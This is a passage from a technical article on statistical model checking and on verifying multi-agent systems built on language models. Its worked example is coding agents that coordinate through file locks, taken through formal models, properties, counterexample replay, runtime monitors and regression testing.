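For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 299 walks. The 1% is the chance that a random walk finds the fault, so it isn't an estimate of how often the fault occurs in practice.

Ordinary sampling can take too many runs to be practical when an event is rare, but two techniques help. In *importance sampling*, the engineer makes the event more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. For example, if the scheduler for the 20 philosophers picks only those who haven't had a turn yet, every run deadlocks in 20 turns. Each order of turns has a probability of 1/20! under this scheduler and 1/20²⁰ under the random one, so each deadlock is given a weight of 20!/20²⁰. Because this weight is the same for every run, a single run gives the exact probability, about 2.3 in 100 million.

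This example is unusually easy because the cause of the deadlock is already known. If the engineer makes the wrong behaviour more common, a few runs with very large weights may dominate the estimate, or the simulation may miss the event altogether.

*Splitting* keeps the probabilities unchanged and divides the path to the event into stages. Here, a run reaches the next stage each time another philosopher takes a left fork without anyone having started to eat. The engineer starts 1,000 runs, records the share that reach the next stage, copies those runs until there are 1,000 again, and repeats the process. Multiplying the shares gives an estimate of the probability of deadlock. Every stage has a success rate of at least 1 in 20, so each share is easy to estimate. With 20 stages, the standard error is about 23% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 830 million runs to be as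 precise. But splitting needs useful stages, which a fault that appears without warning may not have.

### Applications to multi-agent simulations

Large multi-agent simulations often have too many states to search, which makes them good candidates for sampling. *Monitoring Hierarchical Agent-based Simulation Traces* (Herd, Miles and colleagues, 2015) describes how to check a simulated run while it is in progress. At each step, a monitor works out whether a property is already true or false, or still undecided. If it is undecided, the monitor passes on an obligation, which is what the rest of the run must do to satisfy the property.

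Their example has two male and two female agents, each healthy or infected. One run contains seven histories: one for each agent, one for each sex and one for the whole population. An engineer can therefore check whether a particular agent ever becomes infected, or whether all the female agents are ever infected at once.

*Quantitative analysis of multi-agent systems through statistical verification of simulation traces* (Herd, Miles and colleagues, 2018) combines sampling with cutting runs into fragments, and applies this to a swarm of robots. Fragments make it possible to measure how often something happens within runs, as well as how many runs contain it. But fragments of the same run may depend on one another, so treating them as independent would be another case of pseudoreplication.

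MultiVeStA is a statistical model checker that can control an existing simulator. The simulator needs only three operations: reset with a new seed, advance one step, and report a value. *Statistical Model Checking of NetLogo Models* (Pangallo, Giachini and Vandin, 2025) applies statistical model checking to models written in NetLogo, a popular simulation language. NetLogo analysts often have to decide how many independent runs they need. MultiVeStA determines this number by adding runs until each confidence interval is narrow enough.

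Blando, Fagiolo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Model Checking of the Island Model*, applied MultiVeStA to a model of economic growth in which islands stand for technologies. Some agents mine the islands they know, some explore, and others move to islands where miners are doing well. MultiVeStA ran the model in batches of 30 until the 95% confidence interval for the average logarithm of total output was at most 1 wide at each time point.

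The average levelled off at about 10.4 when exploration stopped at step 50, but reached about 22.7 by step 201 when exploration continued. Because the average is on a logarithmic scale, this gap means that typical output was more than 200,000 times higher. Growth was fastest when about 10% of miners left to explore at each step, but the study tried only 11 exploration rates between 0% and 100%, so the best rate could be somewhat higher or lower.

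The study also compared seven pairs of settings and found a significant difference in six. The seventh pair varied how quickly information fades with distance, and its settings of 3 and 5 showed no significant difference at any time point. Blando and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the effect levels off. They report a power of 1.0 for this comparison but don't say for what size of difference, so a small effect remains possible. When agents could carry more than a little of their skill to new islands, results varied too much between runs for the study to reach its precision target.

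Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, tested what happens when a language model makes one agent's decisions in Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In Schelling's model, agents from two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The grid had 400 cells, about 80% of them occupied. One agent used a language model to judge from sentences such as "Sky is beautiful" which neighbours were similar, while the others followed the ordinary rule.

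Before the main experiment, the researchers gave four sizes of the language model Qwen3.5 some simple classification tasks. The two smallest sometimes gave wrong answers or got stuck. The two largest passed every test, and the researchers used the smaller of these in the simulation. Each version of the simulation needed 20 runs. In both versions, the share of agents content to stay where they were rose from about 65% to almost 100% within 60 steps, and t-tests showed no difference between them. The ordinary version took about 2 seconds, and the version with the language model took 8,917 seconds, or almost two and a half hours.

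Blando and colleagues conclude that the language model didn't change the system's behaviour, but their test could hardly have detected a change. One agent among about 320 directly accounts for only 0.3 percentage points of the average, while the intervals could be up to 10 points wide. A property about that agent alone, such as "it classifies every neighbour correctly", would have been more informative.

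Both MultiVeStA studies measured average performance and didn't look for logical faults. The method can do both, but the engineer has to specify each analysis.

### Statistics from TLA+ specifications

The AWS engineers used TLA+, a specification language designed by Lamport, for the model checking described earlier. Its model checker, TLC, traditionally checked safety and liveness but did not collect statistics. Vanlightly's *Obtaining statistical properties through modeling and simulation* describes how Markus Kuppe added the features needed to collect them.

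The example is a group of applications that share message queues. Only one application can be active on a queue at a time. Every 30 seconds, each application checks how many queues it is active on and releases some if it has more than its fair share. Engineers could check that the group eventually reaches a balance, but Vanlightly wanted to know how long this would take.

A Python simulation ran each configuration 4,000 times. With 10 applications that subscribed to 10 queues in random order, the slowest 1% of runs took at least 15 rounds, or almost eight minutes. With 20 of each, the slowest 1% took at least 37 rounds, or about 18 minutes. Vanlightly then tried a change in which applications with enough queues gave up their places in line for other queues, and the group usually balanced much sooner. The TLA+ version of the simulation gave almost identical results.

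The same specification can therefore support both kinds of evaluation, in separate runs. Vanlightly warns that checking temporal properties while collecting statistics distorts the results. TLC also stops each run after 100 steps by default, which would leave out the slowest runs. Only its "generate" mode chooses evenly between the available options, so statistics from the ordinary simulation mode can be badly skewed.

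The probability of deadlock depends on what the scheduler chooses between, even when it chooses uniformly at random. If it picks one of the five philosophers, they deadlock within five turns 3.84% of the time. If it picks one of the moves possible at that moment, they do so 15.8% of the time, about four times as often, because philosophers who can't move no longer use up turns.

TLA+ remains awkward for modelling performance. TLC doesn't support decimal fractions and can only choose randomly by picking evenly from a set, so a one-in-four chance of losing a message is easy to write, but a realistic distribution of network delays is hard to express. There is also no convenient way to weight some actions more heavily than others. Counting messages is simple, but accounting for a message taking longer to reach Tokyo than London requires extra code. Vanlightly acknowledges that statistical code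 can clutter a specification and that many optimizations concern details the specification leaves out. For statistics alone, Vanlightly would probably start with a Python script.

PRISM handles probabilities and costs directly, but its language is so basic that large models become repetitive. If every node in a network keeps a record of every node, four nodes need 16 variables and five need 25. FizzBee, a newer language, keeps probabilities and costs in a file separate from the specification. In one of its examples, a lookup takes 10 milliseconds if the data are in a cache, which happens 20% of the time, and 103 milliseconds if they aren't. The tool reports the average, 84.4 milliseconds. FizzBee is close to the single tool that Brooker wanted.

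### What engineers still have to supply

Das and Mukherjee's objection that logical evaluation can't quantify performance doesn't apply to probabilistic model checking. An engineer could have used one model of their radar agent, with whole-number target counts, to find both the missing instruction and the false-alarm rate.

However, the search would report the missing instruction only if someone had written the property "in every state, some instruction applies". A search for conflicting goals alone would have missed it in PRISM too. The model would also have to match the program. A model based on the paper's text couldn't reveal that the printed algorithm uses a different formula.

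The false-alarm rate would be exact for the model but only as realistic as the assumed target counts. In the earlier comparison, changing those counts changed the rate by a factor of about four. A logical result can be less sensitive to such assumptions. For example, the repaired philosophers' program is free of deadlock under every scheduler, so this result does not depend on how often each philosopher gets a turn.

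Engineers who don't know the probabilities can calculate the deadlock rate for a range of plausible values. If the rate is acceptable across the whole range, they don't need precise values. Otherwise, they know which probability to measure in the real system. In the original philosophers' program, the deadlock rate ranges from 0% to 100% depending on the scheduler, so a useful estimate requires evidence about the scheduler.

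## Evaluating agents built on language models

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had agents built on language models coordinate through a shared file. Each agent had to lock the file before updating it, so that no two agents could claim the same task. Some agents held the lock for too long or never released it. Others asked for a lock they already held, or updated the file without locking it. Even when locking worked, it was a bottleneck, and twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. According to a second account by Cursor, more prompting didn't help.

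That system had both logical faults and a performance problem. The five steps below, taken in order, are one way to evaluate a similar system, in which several coding agents edit a shared repository and must lock a file before changing it. The system has two parts. The *coordination code* is an ordinary program that grants locks and runs tools, and its locking rules are simple enough to check exhaustively. The language model has far too many possible inputs and outputs for that, so engineers have to sample its behaviour.

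### Step 1: Model the coordination code

*AgentVerify* (2026) treats the language model as a nondeterministic component inside a finite-state machine, which has a fixed list of states and moves between them. Whenever the code calls the language model, the model checker covers every output the code would accept.

Take two agents, A and B, and two files, api.py and tests.py. An agent that isn't waiting can request a file, release one, or do something that doesn't affect the locks. If another agent holds the file, the code makes the agent wait and hands the file over when it becomes free. The code refuses a request for a file that the agent already holds. Each file is free, held by A or held by B, which gives nine combinations. Recording who is waiting for which file brings the total to 23 states, and two of them are deadlocks. The search reaches the first like this:

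1. A locks api.py.
2. B locks tests.py.
3. A requests tests.py and waits.
4. B requests api.py and waits.

The second is the same with the files swapped. The remedy for the philosophers' forks also works here. If the code refuses any request for a file that comes earlier in the alphabet than one the agent already holds, 19 states remain and none is a deadlock.

This result holds whatever the language model writes, including outputs that a programmer might not think of, provided the formal model matches the code. For example, Cursor's agents asked for locks they already held. If the code made such an agent wait, the agent would wait forever for itself to release the lock.

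Allowing every output also causes false alarms. Suppose the team puts the alphabetical rule in the prompt instead of the code. The search ignores prompts, so it reports the deadlock again, even if the language model follows the rule every time. The team can either move the rule into the code, which removes the counterexample, or state it as an assumption about the language model and measure in step 4 how often the assumption holds.

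*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) avoids these false alarms by querying the actual language model for its action in each state the system can reach. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of an unsafe outcome. The method needs fixed random seeds and an agent that decides from the current state alone. The paper tests it on small tasks, such as crossing a frozen lake of 16 cells. A coding agent's choices depend on its whole conversation so far, so checking one this way would take far too many prompts.

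*AgentVerify*'s own evaluation is small too, with 15 invented scenarios and a single agent. It checked recorded runs instead of searching every possible output. The temporal logic check scored 87% and simple conditions on individual actions scored 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A version that monitored the agent live scored only 7%, because many violations were spread over more steps than it could track.

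### Step 2: Write the properties

For the repository, the team might start with four properties, for every agent *i* and file *f*:

1. □ (no agents are waiting for one another in a circle)
2. □ (*i* saves *f* → *i* holds *f*)
3. □ (*i* waits for *f* → ◇ *i* holds *f*)
4. □ (*i* saves *f* → nobody else has saved *f* since *i* last read it)

The first mentions a circle because "some agent can move" would still hold if two agents were deadlocked while eighteen others kept working. The second resembles one of *AgentVerify*'s 23 templates, which requires a lock for every write to shared memory.

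The third property covers only agents that are waiting, because the code refuses some requests outright. It fails in the step 1 model even with the alphabetical rule, because an agent may keep a file forever. The team could add a ten-minute limit on each lock and a first-come, first-served queue. The property would then hold, but if 20 agents want the same file, the last may wait 190 minutes.

The fourth is needed because an agent can obey the second and still destroy another agent's work. Suppose A reads api.py without locking it and spends 40 seconds writing a new version. Meanwhile, B locks the file, saves a change and releases it. A then locks the file and saves its version, which erases B's change even though both agents held the lock when they saved.

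Locks don't resolve conflicting goals either. If one agent has to delete a function and another has to extend it, both can follow every rule and still undo each other's work. The team has to check the assignments themselves for such conflicts.

Many teams will want a language model to translate their requirements into logic, but a valid translation can still have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues report figures from Planetarium, a benchmark for translating task descriptions into a formal planning language. GPT-4o wrote valid code 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations had the right meaning. The best language model fine-tuned for the task reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do much better. But any gap between valid and correct translations matters, because a model checker can report that a system satisfies a property that isn't the one the team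 intended.

Newer results are better. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) used language models to translate written plans and their goals into input for a model checker, which then checked whether each plan was valid. With GPT-5, about 7% of the outputs were unusable, and the verdict was right for 95.9% of the rest. GPT-5 did better, at 99.6%, when it judged the plans without the model checker. Some of the formal models GPT-5 wrote also passed the check without fully matching the plan, so a correct verdict still doesn't prove that the translation was correct.

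The simplest way to review a translation is to try it on short runs. Take the requirement "agents must not change a file that another agent is working on". One translation is

□ (*i* saves *f* → no other agent holds *f*)

and another is property 2 above. They disagree about a run in which an agent saves a file that nobody has locked. The first formula allows it and the second forbids it. The person who wrote the requirement can say which is right without reading either formula. As in the dialysis study described earlier, a solver can find such disagreements automatically if the language model translates each requirement several times.

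One of *AgentVerify*'s templates forbids an agent from ever sending an email after deleting something. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to delete a temporary file and email a summary to a manager. The paper counts this as a violation because no human gave approval between the two actions, but the template doesn't mention approval, so it would forbid the email even if a human had approved it.

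Reviewers should also introduce a fault deliberately by removing the lock check from the model. If property 2 still passes, something is wrong. The model may contain no "save" move, in which case the property holds trivially.

Other methods reduce errors during translation. Some tools ask the user about ambiguous wording. *FormalJudge* (2026) breaks a request into small constraints, uses a language model only to interpret each one, and leaves the logic that combines them to a solver. According to Dantas and colleagues, such methods help but don't guarantee a correct meaning, and no study they reviewed got the error rate below 10% for open-ended tasks.

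### Step 3: Check the model and replay the counterexamples

A counterexample found by the model checker may not occur in the real system, so the next step is to try it there. To test the deadlock, an engineer replaces the language model with a script and leaves the rest of the real code in place. The script sends the four requests from step 1, waiting for each to take effect before sending the next.

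If both agents end up waiting, the fault in the code is real. The engineer can then put the language model back and run it repeatedly from the point just before the deadlock to see how often it makes the requests that cause it, which helps decide how urgent the repair is. But even if none of 30 runs deadlocked, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%, and a different language model might behave differently.

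If the real code doesn't follow the script, the model is wrong. For example, the lock tool may return "busy" instead of making the agent wait. The engineer should then correct the model and search again, because the failed replay rules out only that one run. The corrected model may well contain a livelock, in which both agents keep their files and retry forever.

Some tools produce counterexamples that are easier to replay. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose specifications for a program and a bounded model checker tests them on all inputs up to a fixed limit. When a check fails, the checker gives concrete values that an engineer can feed into the program. Passing does not rule out failures beyond the limit.

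The closest published example of replay on agent software is in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026). Khan reproduced a lost change, much like the one property 4 forbids, in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. The evidence came from an open bug report and the project's own test, so Khan used the formal model to explain a fault that was already known. Khan also showed that LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, could carry out a language model's actions in a different order from the one requested.

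### Step 4: Run the system with monitors

Next, the team runs the whole system many times with the real language model, while a monitor checks each run against the properties. *RV4JaCa* (Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues, 2022) describes such a monitor for a classical multi-agent program that helps staff allocate hospital beds. The monitor intercepts every message between agents, compares the sequence with a formal protocol, and can warn the agents involved when a message violates the protocol. The coding agents' monitor would do the same with lock requests and saved files.

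The team should record violations and performance for the same runs, so that it can see whether runs with violations were also slower or failed more tests. Suppose 30 runs take 48 minutes on average, none deadlocks, and four contain a stale edit (a save that breaks property 4). The 95% interval for the share of runs with a stale edit is 5% to 30%, and the team can compare the times and test results of those four runs with the rest.

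Khan's study does this for several faults that arise when agents share data. It divides an agent's work into reading, generating and writing, and the generating stage can take seconds or minutes, during which other agents may change what the agent has read. Khan defines four *concurrency anomalies* formally. In the repository they would look like this:

| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Stale generation | A saves a change based on an old version of a file |
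| Phantom tool | A plans to use a testing tool, but someone removes it before A acts |
| Causal cascade | A builds on B's change, the system withdraws B's change, and A's work stays |
| Tool-effect reordering | A email announcing a fix goes out before the fix is saved |

A model checker found a counterexample for each, using at most two agents, two shared items and four operations. These faults also exist in larger systems, because the extra agents could stay idle. But finding no faults in a small system does not by itself show that larger systems have none. Khan also proved that the anomaly detectors match the anomalies' formal definitions, except the cascade detector, which uses a broader definition and flags some harmless runs.

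In 300 sessions with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions on three kinds of task. Khan designed the tasks at both extremes to produce those results, so the figures don't show how common the problem is in practice. Fresh information changed the agent's decision in between 0% and 100% of the flagged stale reads, depending on the agent's role, so counting violations is not a substitute for measuring results.

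The study also found that prevention by locking used up to 1.6 times as many tokens (the units of text that language models process) with GPT-4o and up to 2.3 times as many with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An agent can instead work without locks, check before saving whether anything it read has changed, and start again if it has. This method used about 8% more tokens on one kind of task, a difference that appeared only in a paired analysis.

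Monitors can also supply the probabilities that the model in step 1 lacks. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes building a Markov decision process from an agent's behaviour while it works. Developers define the states and actions, the tool counts how often each action leads to each state, and Storm uses the resulting model to estimate quantities such as the probability of success and the expected number of steps left.

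Suppose the monitors have recorded 200 locks by the coding agents, and in 10 cases the agent finished its task without releasing the file. The estimated chance that an agent abandons a lock in this way is 5%. If a task needs four locks, the chance of at least one abandoned lock is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If twenty agents each do one such task, they will abandon four locks on average, and the chance of at least one is 98%. With the ten-minute limit, each abandoned lock could block a file for several minutes. The calculation assumes that every lock carries the same independent risk, which would be wrong if agents abandon locks more often late in a long session.

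Koohestani applied *AgentGuard* to a single agent that repairs programs, as a proof of concept, and left multi-agent systems to future work. The paper doesn't report how accurate the estimates were.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a learned Markov chain to intervene before a violation. It estimates the probability that the run will stay safe and acts when this falls below a threshold. Simple counting would give a probability of zero to any move not yet observed, so *ProbGuard* adds a small constant to the count of every move that experts consider possible. If none of the 200 locks had been abandoned, adding 1 to each of the two outcomes would give an estimate of 1 in 202 instead of zero. This estimate depends on the chosen constant, so it is mainly a precaution against treating abandonment as impossible.

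In driving simulations, *ProbGuard* warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance, using a threshold that caused no false alarms. For household agents, prompting the agent again when risk was high reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. Stopping the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but fewer tasks were completed than with prompting. As with the verifier tax, recording only violations would hide this trade-off. Wang and colleagues tested only these two settings, and neither involved a team of agents sharing files.

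### Step 5: Repeat both checks after every change

Changing the language model can change how agents behave under the same rules, as the deadlock rates in *DPBench* showed. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran the same auction with two language models. Each agent's best strategy under the rules was to bid what the item was worth to it. One model did so in all 30 trials and the other in only one, though its bids were usually close to that value. The item went to the right bidder every time with both models, so a test of the outcome alone would have found no difference.

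The logical check from step 1 covers every output that the code accepts, so a new language model or prompt doesn't invalidate it. A new tool might, because it adds moves that the check didn't cover. For example, a tool that renames files could let an agent bypass the alphabetical rule. The team should still rerun the check after every change, since it takes little time and may catch one that nobody mentioned. Any assumption about the language model, such as "it always releases its locks", needs evidence from new runs.

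Performance tests cost much more to repeat. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes regression tests, which check whether a change has made an agent worse. Each test ends in a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result. Suppose the coding agents used to finish 90% of their tasks, and the team wants to rule out a drop of 10 points. With a new language model, they finish 25 of 30, or 83%. The 95% interval runs from 66% to 93%, which includes both the old rate and the unacceptable rate of 80%, so the team needs more runs.

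Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop in success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the drop. This is about right if the team already knows the old success rate was 90%. If it has to measure both versions, the usual approximation gives about 210 runs of each. At $5 to $15 per run, Bhardwaj's 100 runs in each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for every change tested.

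*AgentAssay* reduces this cost in several ways. In experiments with five language models and three kinds of task, Wald's sequential test cut the number of trials by 78%. Another method condenses each run into a *behavioural fingerprint*, a short list of numbers that describe features such as which tools the agent used. Comparing fingerprints detected 86% of changes in a setting where comparing pass rates detected none. The team should investigate a changed fingerprint before calling it a regression, since an agent that uses fewer tools may have become more efficient.

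Recorded runs can also save money, because if the team adds a property, it can check old recordings for it without running the agents again. But if the team changes the language model, recordings of the old model provide no evidence about the new one. The 7,605 trials in the experiments cost $227 in total, or about three cents each, so the tasks were far smaller than a long coding session.

### Acting on the results

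Researchers have so far demonstrated steps 1 to 3, and the learned models in step 4, only on small systems. Dantas and colleagues found that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic programming task may take hundreds. They also warn that checking agents one at a time misses faults that arise between them. Khan's study is the broadest, with formal definitions, counterexamples, monitored runs and costs, but none of the studies above applies all five steps to one multi-agent system.

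A team that follows the steps on its own system will get one of four combinations of results. If the performance test is inconclusive, the team needs to do more runs before using the table.

| Logical check | Performance test | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Release the system under the conditions tested, keep the monitors on, and repeat both checks after the next change. |
| Pass | Fail | Find out where the time or the failures come from. If agents mostly wait for locks, try shorter locks, fewer agents or checks before saving, then verify the new design. |
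| Fail | Pass | Hold the release and replay the counterexample. If it is real, repair the code, however good the average looks. If it isn't, correct the model and search again. |
| Fail | Fail | Replay the counterexample and repair any real fault first, since it may be causing the poor performance. Then measure again. |
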